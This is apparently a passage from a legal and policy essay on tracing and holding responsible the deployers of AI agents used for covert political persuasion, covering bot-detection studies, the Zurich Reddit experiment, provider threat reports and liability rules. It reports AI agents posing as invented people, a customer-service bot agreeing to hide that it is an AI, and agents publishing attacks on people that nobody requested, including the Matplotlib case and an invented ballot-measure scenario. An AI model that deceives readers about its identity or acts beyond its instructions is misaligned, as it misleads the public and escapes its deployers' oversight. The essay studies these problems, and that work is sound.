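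The legal basis for sponsor disclosure is firm for paid election advertising and less certain for free posts. Intent disclosure is the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge, although it was the one that weakened persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A law requiring deployers to publish the instructions they give their agents would force them to reveal campaign strategy, and one dictating the wording of the disclosure would force them to describe their advocacy in the state's terms.

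### The European approach

Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. European judges weigh how much the restriction limits speech against what it achieves, rather than sorting laws into levels of scrutiny as American courts do. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. An American court would almost certainly strike down such a ban.

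European law also protects anonymity, but weighs it against other interests. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Austria because its courts had ordered a newspaper to identify people who posted comments about politicians, without first weighing the commenters' interest in staying anonymous.

The EU's AI Act builds some of this weighing into its rules. For a deepfake that is evidently satirical or artistic, Article 50 requires disclosure, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. If Kohls published his Harris video professionally for a European audience, he would probably have to disclose that he used AI, but a line in the description might be enough.

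## Tracing an account to the person who runs it

A disclosure rule can be enforced against a covert deployer only if someone can prove who the deployer is. An investigator has to show that software runs the accounts, that one operator controls them, and that a particular person or organisation is paying or directing that operator. Evidence for one claim often does little to support the others.

### Spotting an automated account

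Most investigations begin with something odd in the accounts' behaviour or language, or with a leak. Readers rarely notice anything odd, as Yan and colleagues found in group chats. Software does better if it has enough posts from the same account.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested detectors on posts from real Twitter bots. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI post higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On single posts, five existing approaches scored between 0.54 and 0.62, and the researchers' own best detector reached 0.72. When they averaged the scores of each account's posts, their best detector reached 0.989, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. Each of the non-profit's 40 accounts would publish 20 posts in three days.

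Those bots were easy to detect, because the people who compiled the data had found them through posts that revealed they were bots. The bots also predate current models. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and they oppose using their detector for automatic bans.

An account's history is harder to fake than its prose. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained a classifier on details such as an account's age, followers and profile. It scored 0.977 on 2,432 Twitter accounts, while a classifier that used text scored 0.830. But 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to prominent people, so the humans were unusually easy to recognise. Katyal acknowledges that the method would miss accounts that an operator has stolen or built up over time. Operators can also buy old accounts.

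Even a good classifier flags many real people as bots when bots are rare. Katyal's classifier found 89% of the bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots, but bots made up 43% of the data. Suppose 4,000 accounts are discussing the ballot measure and the only bots are the non-profit's 40. At the same error rates, the classifier would flag about 36 of the 40 bots and about 200 real people.

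Language models have not solved the problem of telling bot accounts from human ones. In *MAG-Bot*, Zhao and Qi (2026) gave models the profile, activity and recent posts of each of 585 accounts. One model classified 58% correctly, and a team of specialised agents classified 70%. The paper's other scores imply that more than 70% of the accounts were bots, so labelling every account a bot would have been about as accurate.

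Linking accounts to one another requires different clues. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost a third of the total. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) attributes all four to one operator, partly because they commented on the same posts in rapid succession. Each account's comments were more varied than a typical account's, so a search for repeated phrases alone would have missed the connection.

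### Who holds the records

Suspicion about an account does not identify its owner. For that, investigators need records that private companies hold.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How a US investigator can get it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details, login times and internet addresses | The platform | Subpoena | The operator bought the accounts or hid its location |
| Instructions to the model and the resulting text | The model's provider | Warrant in a criminal case; otherwise a demand to the deployer | The provider kept no logs, or the model ran on the deployer's own machine |
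| The server that ran the agent | A hosting company | Subpoena for the customer's name, warrant for the contents | The host is abroad |
| Contracts and payments | Banks, contractors and the deployer | Subpoena | The money passed through an intermediary |

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs official access to platform records. Officials can use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval in advance, to obtain a subscriber's name, address, login records and means of payment. To obtain the content of messages, they generally need a warrant, which a judge will issue only on probable cause that a crime has occurred. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas while investigating, before filing a lawsuit. The FEC cannot open an investigation while it lacks a quorum.

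Private individuals have a harder time because they usually have to sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the platform. To protect anonymous speech, California courts first require evidence that the claim has merit. The House candidate in the invented case could try this if the agent told defamatory lies, but a reply that only urges people to vote against the candidate gives no grounds to sue.

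Tracing an account takes longer when its host is in another country, because investigators normally need help from that country's authorities. Since August 2026, prosecutors in one EU country have been able to order an online service in another to hand over data within ten days. That power covers criminal cases, so it usually can't be used over a missing AI Act label, which leads only to an administrative fine.

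The provider's logs may contain the best evidence, which is the deployer's own instructions. Civil courts can sometimes order a provider to hand over such records, as a federal court did in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit when it ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no logs, and no provider monitors an openly available model. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite experiments in which small open models on ordinary hardware made it cheaper and faster to write political posts for invented personas. When a deployer runs a model this way, the instructions are on the deployer's own computer, which investigators can seize only once they know whose it is.

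Many of these precautions still leave a payment trail, since someone has to pay for the work. A payment helped expose the consultant behind the fake Biden calls. But the trail can stop at a contractor, as it did for Anthropic with LKM, whose clients are unnamed.

### The University of Zurich experiment

In the best-documented case of undisclosed AI accounts in a debate forum, none of these records identified the operators. They came forward themselves.

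The forum, r/ChangeMyView on Reddit, has almost 4 million users, who award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the research team's own summary, explains how the four-month experiment worked:

1. Software picked posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each one to a method of writing replies.
2. The "generic" method used only the post. The "personalised" method also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" method used a model trained on comments that had won deltas.
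3. Models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The team excluded posts that users later deleted, and the remaining 478 may not have been typical. A delta also shows only that someone conceded a point in a public thread, not that they still held the new opinion a week later.

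The accounts posted under invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one wrote as a survivor of statutory rape and another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* found claims to a personal identity or experience in 43% of the 1,532 comments the forum's moderators later archived.

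The researchers say they read every comment before it appeared to check that it was not harmful. Their approval would probably have exempted the experiment from AB 410, California's failed bot bill, even though the experiment deceived every reader. The team reports in its summary that no user suspected AI was involved.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts", according to the Deccan Herald. But he also said that it learned of the experiment only after it had ended, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit had apparently recognised fake accounts without discovering who ran them. The number of accounts is uncertain. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the team said it had created 13, while *How Far Did They Go?* counts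 34. The other 21 may be accounts that Reddit had already removed.

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the community on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but at first refused to stop publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. The team then decided not to publish.

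After the researchers confessed, it was still unclear who was legally responsible. They had asked the moderators not to reveal their names. Blonski, a data protection official concerned about the profiling of Reddit users, told SWI swissinfo.ch that she did not know whether the university, its faculty or individual researchers had carried out the work, so she could not yet tell whom to investigate.

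### What AI companies find in their logs

Covert operators who use a commercial model leave evidence with its provider, and some of the most useful evidence is paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes banning accounts from Russia that were running a campaign in Latin America. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the operators had disguised their location. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them produce campaign material.

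The reports described the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local researchers apparently worked in good faith, unaware that Russians employed them. If the police had questioned them, they would have honestly named the centre as their employer. The logs showed a superior further up the chain, who remains unidentified.

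Operators' progress reports are not reliable evidence that an influence campaign worked, because the people who write them want to impress their bosses. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI checked the operators' claims and concluded that stories planted in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

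Other operators have also exposed themselves through their requests to AI providers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, but the user's later requests to edit status reports revealed a much wider effort. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that requested code to automate logins on several social networks. Such a request can link a provider's customer to accounts on other platforms if the provider and the platforms share information.

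Providers publish these findings voluntarily, and outsiders cannot check the logs behind them. The companies sometimes report the limits of their evidence. When X accounts from two suspected Chinese operations posted the same images, OpenAI called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Operators also split their work between models, so each provider sees only part of it. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that it had disrupted the same actor Anthropic described in a separate threat report.

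### The GoLaxy leak

The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts how GoLaxy's internal documents came to light by accident. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to a set of Chinese PDFs. Goldstein suspected spam, but he used a language model to translate passages, then asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to help. The 399 pages describe a system for collecting data on individuals, building their psychological profiles and creating AI personas tailored to each person.

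According to the New York Times report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy publicly advertises data collection and public opinion analysis, but in the documents it claims to be able to reshape opinion for the Chinese government. GoLaxy denied the allegations. After the Times asked for comment, parts of GoLaxy's website disappeared, including a section on its government relationships. Vanderbilt has since published the documents in an online archive, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so other researchers can check the translation and interpretation.

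The leak is strong evidence of what GoLaxy offered and who it wanted to sell to, but weaker evidence about any particular account. The files include profiles of Republican members of Congress, but these do not show that a persona ever contacted them. Benson and Goldstein think the personas were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States.

A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, which claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) places GoLaxy among the for-profit firms that help the Communist Party influence opinion abroad. When a contractor runs a campaign, a government can benefit without its name appearing on any account or invoice.

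### Labels on automated accounts

Leaks and confessions depend on luck, so several proposals would build attribution into accounts from the start. The simplest is a platform label. X lets the owner of an automated account add a label naming the human-run account responsible for it. Telegram gives bots a separate type of account, normally with a username ending in "bot".

Both systems depend on the operator's cooperation. Software can run an ordinary Telegram account, and X cannot label an account that it thinks a person runs. X's rules also prohibit automated replies based only on keyword searches, which may be how the non-profit's agent finds people complaining about traffic. If so, and if X noticed the accounts, it could ban all 40 without deciding whether any state law applied.

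Outside researchers with access to platform data could look for accounts that act together, although naming the people behind them would still require a platform's private records and legal authority. The Regulatory Review points out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to data, and that no American law does.

### Identifiers for agents

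An agent identifier would connect an agent to a registered deployer. The deployer would prove its legal identity to a registry and receive a digital key. The agent would use the key to sign what it posts, and the platform would check the signature against the registry. The platform could then show readers the deployer's name, or disclose it only to officials with a court order.

Parts of a system for tracing accounts already exist for other purposes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on Web Bot Auth, a method for automated visitors to sign their requests so that websites can verify who runs them. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST began work on standards for AI agents, including how organisations should identify them and control their access. These projects help a shop or an employer recognise an agent, but they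 don't let someone reading a political thread see who sent it. OpenAI also asks some business customers for a government ID before they can use certain models, which creates a private record linking a named person to an account.

A public registry would list every campaign group, dissident and hobbyist who used an agent to speak. Even a sealed registry could leak, or a future government could open it. For a small group with unpopular opinions, a registry would come close to the forced identification that the Supreme Court rejected in *McIntyre*.

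A covert operator would not register. Its agent could post through the same web page that people use, and the post would be unsigned, like any human user's. An identifier becomes hard to avoid only if platforms treat every unsigned account with suspicion, and then people would need a way to prove that they are human.

### Proof that a user is a person

In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government, would give one credential to each person it verified as real. Cryptography would let people prove to a website that they held a credential without giving their name, and would stop websites from linking their activity. Each website could then limit how many accounts a credential opens. With a limit of one account per credential, the non-profit would need 40 willing people for its 40 neighbours.

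World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to issue digital proof that each is a unique human. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting this data there. Reddit may soon ask users to show their faces, according to the headline of a March 2026 Mint article cited in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026). After the Zurich case, BitDegree's *AI Bots Fooled Reddit* reported that Reddit planned to check that users are human without collecting their names. EU countries must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which will let people prove facts such as their age without showing a full identity document. The wallets were not designed to limit how many social media accounts a person can open.

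The privacy risk depends on who issues the credentials and what data they keep. Websites may receive no identifying data, but an issuer that scans irises or checks passports handles data that people cannot easily replace after a leak. People without documents could lose the ability to comment, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics.

Operators could also rent real people's credentials, much as IntelEye bought accounts. A rented credential would pass every check because it belongs to a real person. The cyborg propaganda that Kunst and colleagues describe needs no fraud, because verified supporters post it. Kunst and colleagues propose classifying the companies that run the campaign apps behind it as political action committees, which would have to disclose their funding. The duty to disclose would then fall on a business with customers and contracts, which is easier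 to find than the source of an anonymous post.

### Tracing the invented neighbours

The non-profit would be fairly easy to trace once someone suspected it. If it took no precautions, X would probably see 40 accounts logging in from the same few addresses. California's attorney general could subpoena the email addresses and phone numbers used to open the accounts. Bank records would show $6,000 going to an AI company, and the attorney general could then demand the agent's instructions from the non-profit.

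Tracing is hardest at the start, because no single account posts suspiciously often and only X sees all 40 side by side. If the non-profit had hired a foreign consultant who used bought accounts and an open model, the non-profit's books would show only a consulting fee. An investigator might then need an employee willing to talk, or the consultant's own files.

If investigators obtained the instructions, they would have proof of who set the agent to work on the ballot measure, but the instructions would contain nothing about attacking the House candidate.

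## Responsibility for what an agent says on its own

Finding the deployer and its instructions doesn't settle who is responsible for posts the instructions never mentioned. Nobody at the non-profit wrote, read or requested the 1,140 attacks on the House candidate. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, prefer to handle such problems through lawsuits under existing liability law rather than through new rules. But many existing laws require intent. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

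### An attack that nobody seems to have ordered

The best-documented example is the article that the agent MJ Rathbun published in February 2026 about Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to blog often about its work. According to the operator's statement in The Shamblog, he mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and when it told him about a comment, he usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file, which it could edit, contained instructions to have strong opinions and push back, but none to attack anyone.

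Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His evidence is circumstantial. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, and The Shamblog places the article eight hours into that period. Shambaugh also thinks that a person could not have researched and written the posts so quickly by hand. But outsiders have not seen the operator's messages to the agent, and the operator has good reason to play down his role.

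Nobody traced the operator. Shambaugh invited him to come forward, anonymously if he wished, and to prove ownership by posting a unique key on one of the agent's accounts. The operator came forward by posting a statement on the agent's blog, which showed that he controlled it, but he did not give his name. Shambaugh found clues to his location and chose not to publish them.

The operator's conduct after publication may matter more legally than his instructions. When the agent reported negative feedback, he told it only that it "should act more professional". He kept it running for six days after the article appeared, and the article stayed online even after the agent posted an apology.

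Companies have had similar trouble with agents they run themselves. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler. According to Stanger and Schneier's *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), xAI blamed a code update independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. In 2026 xAI told a federal court that Grok's output is protected speech. Stanger and Schneier argue that people must answer for the machines they build. It would be odd if a company could claim its software's words as its own speech when a state regulates them and disown them when they cause harm.

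### Knowing deception and a duty to ensure

Whether a law covers posts that nobody asked an AI agent to make depends mostly on the mental state the law requires, such as knowledge or intent. The table compares the main rules. Courts have applied few of them to AI agents, so several answers are only the most likely readings.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Mental element | Does it reach posts nobody asked for? |
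|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | The person using the bot | Intent to mislead about identity, and knowing deception about content | Rarely |
| New Jersey's bot law | The person using the bot | None | Yes, if they solicit support |
| AB 410 (failed) | The person using the bot | None | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | The deployer | None, but intent affects the fine | Yes |
| Federal reports of campaign spending | Whoever spends the money | A purpose of influencing a federal election | Doubtful until the deployer knows |
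| FTC rule on fake testimonials | The business that creates them | None for a breach; knowledge for penalties | Yes, if they promote products |
| Ban on AI-voice calls without consent | The caller | None; a knowing breach can triple the damages | Yes |
| FARA's duty to label | The foreign agent | Wilfulness, for a criminal conviction | Only if they serve the foreign principal |
| California's SB 1159, from 2027 | Anyone using AI in a government process | Knowledge | Not until the deployer knows |
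| Defamation of a candidate | The publisher | Knowledge that the claim is false, or reckless disregard for the truth | Rarely, until the deployer knows |

California's 2018 bot law requires officials to prove what the deployer intended. The California Legislature's text of AB 410, the failed bill to strengthen that law, would have required a person using an autonomous bot to "ensure" that it disclosed what it was and answered truthfully when asked. If the bot failed to do so, the person would have broken the law regardless of intent.

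The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described WIRED magazine's test of a customer-service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but when the testers suggested that a patient might feel uncomfortable talking to an AI, it agreed to hide that it was one. A clinic that deployed this bot in good faith would not have broken the 2018 law, but would have broken AB 410 when the bot lied.

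AB 410 had no defence for a person who had taken reasonable care, so it probably imposed strict liability, meaning liability without fault. It also required the bot to refrain from "attempting to mislead" people about its identity, so courts would have had to decide whether software can attempt anything. The duties to disclose and to answer truthfully avoid that problem because officials only have to read what the bot wrote.

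### Treating the agent as a tool

The simplest way to hold a deployer responsible is to treat the agent as its tool. Someone who sends a thousand letters with a mailing program is the sender of them all, even if the program garbles some. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that a court would take this view of a government department's AI agent, because the department configured it, gave it credentials and presented it to citizens as acting for the department.

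Companies have tried to deny responsibility for what their software says and failed. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$812. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it described as "above all an expression of Google’s business activities" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

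Google and Air Canada presented the software's words under their own names, whereas the non-profit's 40 accounts do not post under its name. But a deployer shouldn't be better off for hiding its name.

Treating the agent as the deployer's tool makes its posts the deployer's acts but does not show what the deployer intended. Desai and Riedl imagine someone who orders 200,000 false posts about Donald Trump and Nancy Pelosi and disguises them as the work of many different people. That order proves the intent. The non-profit gave no order to attack the candidate, so calling the agent its tool would show only that the non-profit opposed her by accident.

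Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that contract law has a solution to this problem. When software makes a contract that no person has reviewed, the law finds the owner's intent in the decision to deploy the software for making contracts. That is reasonable because the owner wanted contracts. An owner's decision to deploy an agent to campaign for a bus line is much weaker evidence that the owner wanted to defeat a candidate for Congress.

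### Does the law of principal and agent fit?

The law of principal and agent makes people responsible for what others do on their behalf, sometimes including acts they did not foresee or want. Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which describes agency as a consensual relationship between two persons. Software is not a person and can't consent, so the law does not fit an AI agent directly.

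*AI Agents are not ready* also finds that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while a model's trainers, its host, the application's developers and the user all shape what an AI agent does. It adds that the threat of liability can't deter software the way it might deter an employee.

Scholars disagree about how the law should assign responsibility for an AI agent's conduct. Gervais and Nay think that courts can attribute the conduct to human principals without treating the AI as a legal person. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly and would use it to identify harms to prevent. They would do this partly through the technical interfaces that software uses to act on other services,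 since these can block actions the agent has no authority to take.

If a court did apply agency law by analogy, it would have to decide whether the attacks were part of the agent's job. They might be if the candidate opposed the ballot measure and the agent attacked her to help the measure pass. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent with authority to refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A refund within that limit is authorised even if a citizen obtained it on a false premise. The non-profit set no such limits, so it would struggle to argue that its agent had exceeded its authority.

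A principal can also be responsible for what an agent only appears to have permission to do. That rule would not make the non-profit responsible here, because readers of the 40 accounts did not know it was involved.

Intent is the hardest part of applying agency law to AI agents. If an employee had secretly posted the attacks, a court could often treat the employee's knowledge as the employer's. Software has no knowledge for a court to attribute to anyone. If an agent posts the attacks instead, the candidate can therefore face the same 1,140 attacks without anyone having intended them.

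Ayres and Balkin propose presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and holding the people who use it to a standard of reasonable care. Courts could not easily apply this proposal to California's bot law, which requires the person using the bot to have the intent.

### Negligent supervision

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm, whether or not the harm was intended. Ayres and Balkin compare careless deployers to employers who fail to train or supervise their staff. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers know or ought to know that such harm can occur, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. After the Matplotlib case, a deployer could hardly claim that no one could expect an agent to attack someone, but it could still argue that it had no reason to expect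 an attack on a particular candidate.

But a voter who mistakes an agent for a neighbour has rarely suffered the kind of harm that courts compensate in negligence cases. A House candidate who sues for defamation must, as a public figure, prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice when someone designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true. The non-profit's instruction to support a ballot measure is very different from such a prompt.

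Conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google tests how a plaintiff can prove actual malice when software wrote the words. He sued over false statements that Google's AI tools made about him, and Google lost a bid to end the case in July 2026 (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls his theory "sensational" because it involves a chatbot that allegedly made incriminating statements about Google. The chatbot's claims about Google's motives are weak evidence, since it could have invented them too.

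The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault, including negligence, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Leaving the posts up

Someone who approves an unauthorised act afterwards can become responsible for it, which lawyers call ratification. The person must know the main facts, but can approve the act without saying anything, for example by keeping the benefits. Like the rest of agency law, ratification strictly applies only to acts by another person, not by software.

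Defamation law can reach a similar result without treating the software as an agent. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a tavern's washroom wall had an insulting message about a woman written on it. Her husband told the bartender, who did not remove it promptly. A California appeals court held that a jury could find that the tavern's owner had published the message by leaving it up. A deployer can remove posts from its own accounts much more easily. If the article about Shambaugh was defamatory, the legal position of the agent's operator became much worse when he knew about it and left it online.

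Because responsibility depends so much on knowledge, a deployer may prefer not to check what its agent says, but this protects it only partly. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Under that test, a non-profit that simply never reads its agent's posts would probably not count as knowing their content, but it might if it guessed what complaints about the posts said and deleted them unread.

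### What California's AB 316 changes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. When a plaintiff sues a person or company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm, the defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts notes that the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and calls it "narrow but targeted".

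A defendant can still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else shares the blame. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence the bill left open, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while the California Federation of Labor Unions supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

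If the non-profit's agent falsely says that a named bus driver was drunk at work and he sues, he would generally have to prove negligence, not actual malice, because he is a private person. The non-profit could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the false statement, or that the company that supplied the model shares the blame.

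AB 316 leaves most of the problem of unrequested posts unsolved:

- It creates no new right to sue, so the plaintiff needs a claim under some other law.
- It does not remove any law's mental element. A deployer that denies meaning to deceive anyone is disputing part of the plaintiff's case, not blaming the AI's autonomy.
- It does not require a label or a report.
- It does not decide how a deployer and an AI company share liability.
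- It may not help public officials enforce disclosure laws, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and a missing label does not harm the state in the usual sense.

### When a person approves the posts

Exceptions for human review can weaken a disclosure duty. AB 410 covered only autonomous bots and left open how much review would exempt one. An employee could spend two seconds on each of the day's 300 replies and approve them all in ten minutes, and the non-profit could then argue that its agent wasn't autonomous. Such token review would not be enough under the EU's guidelines.

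Reviewing posts also creates a legal risk for the deployer. An employee who reads and approves an attack on the House candidate knows about it, so the non-profit can't claim that it spent money only on a local campaign. A deployer whose employee approves posts without reading them is trying to avoid the label by pointing to the employee's approval, while also avoiding responsibility for the posts because the employee didn't know what was in them.

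Approval records can show that a review was a sham. If one employee approved 9,000 posts at two seconds each without changing or rejecting any, officials could reasonably conclude that nobody had reviewed them. A law could require the deployer to keep these records, and could count a post as reviewed only if someone with the power to reject it had read it before publication.

Readers do not learn who is speaking when a person reviews an agent's posts. It would therefore be better to require accounts in the names of invented people to disclose that a machine writes the posts, even if a person approves them, and to let review affect only the deployer's responsibility for the content. A citizen who uses AI to polish posts on her own account would not need a label.

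### The invented case before and after day 12

During the first 11 days, the agent publishes 3,300 posts, all about the ballot measure. The non-profit asked for this advocacy and should answer for it, although it did not choose the words. It may not have broken California's bot law, which is violated only if there is knowing deception about the content. If the audience were in the EU, the missing labels would be a breach from day 1.

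From day 12, the agent publishes another 4,560 posts about the measure, and the same conclusions apply. The 1,140 attacks are different because the non-profit did not ask for them. If nobody notices them before the campaign ends, the only rules that clearly apply are those that don't depend on what the non-profit knew or intended. Among these, the EU's labelling rule covers the attacks, but New Jersey's bot law may not. The non-profit has a reasonable argument that it does not have to file a report with the FEC. It was careless, since reading a few replies each day would probably have revealed the attacks, but carelessness alone does not violate California's bot law.

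Now suppose an employee discovers the attacks at the end of day 20 and does nothing. By then the agent has published 540 attacks, and it goes on to publish 600 more for $400. The cost of those 600 alone passes the FEC's $250 reporting threshold on day 27. The non-profit can no longer say it didn't mean to spend money on a federal race, because it kept paying for an agent it knew was attacking a candidate. Leaving the first 540 posts online is evidence that it approved of those too, although its purpose was local when it paid for them.

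If some of the attacks falsely claim that the candidate took a bribe, the employee's discovery also affects a defamation case. The candidate would struggle to prove actual malice for attacks made before day 20. If the employee knows that the claim is false, or seriously doubts it, and lets the agent repeat it, the candidate has a much stronger case.

When the non-profit discovers the attacks, it should stop the agent, save copies of the posts and then take the posts down. Saving copies protects it from being accused of destroying evidence. If it stopped the agent that night, the attacks would have cost $360, which is still above the reporting threshold if the FEC counted them. The non-profit would be wise to file the report anyway and explain what happened.

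### Clauses that would reach the deployer

A legislature could impose the basic duty in two sentences:

> A person who sets an automated system to publish messages to the public must ensure that every account it uses is clearly labelled as automated. It is no defence that the person did not write, read or request a message.

The law would also need clauses that do the following:

- Define the deployer by who decides the agent's purpose, and include anyone who controls a company used for the campaign. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI can run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, so a duty on "the person using the bot" might fall on a company with no staff or assets.
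- Treat the agent's posts as the deployer's own, whether or not anyone asked for them.
- Require no mental element for an order to add the label or for a small penalty, but require knowledge for a large one.
- Bar the defence that the AI acted autonomously when public officials sue, as well as when injured people do.
- Require the deployer to keep its instructions and the agent's posts for a fixed period, so that officials can check what it knew.

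Duties that depend on what the agent says need a different approach. The non-profit could not report attacks it didn't know about. The reporting deadline could start on the day the deployer discovered the posts, or would have discovered them with reasonable checks.

Hobbyists have a strong objection to strict liability for everything an agent says. The newsletter Hyperdimensional asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear the risk when an AI does something they could not have foreseen. Its examples include an outsider who hijacks the system with hidden instructions and an AI sales agent that defames another business. The objection is much weaker against requiring a label, which costs nothing and stays in the account's name whatever the agent writes.

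AB 410's duty to answer truthfully would be harder for a hobbyist to meet, since they may have no way to test how an agent responds under pressure. A defence for people who took reasonable precautions would help. Britain has one for printed election material, which lets a person accused of omitting the imprint argue that the cause was beyond their control and that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the omission.

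Open-source developers can also object that they can't supervise copies of their software on other people's computers. The Matplotlib agent ran on OpenClaw, a widely available program for running AI agents, and Shambaugh found no sign that its operator had needed to disable any safeguards. Some proposals in Congress would still make developers liable. According to Stanciuc, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would do so if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A disclosure duty that falls only on deployers avoids this objection, unless the developer also runs an agent.

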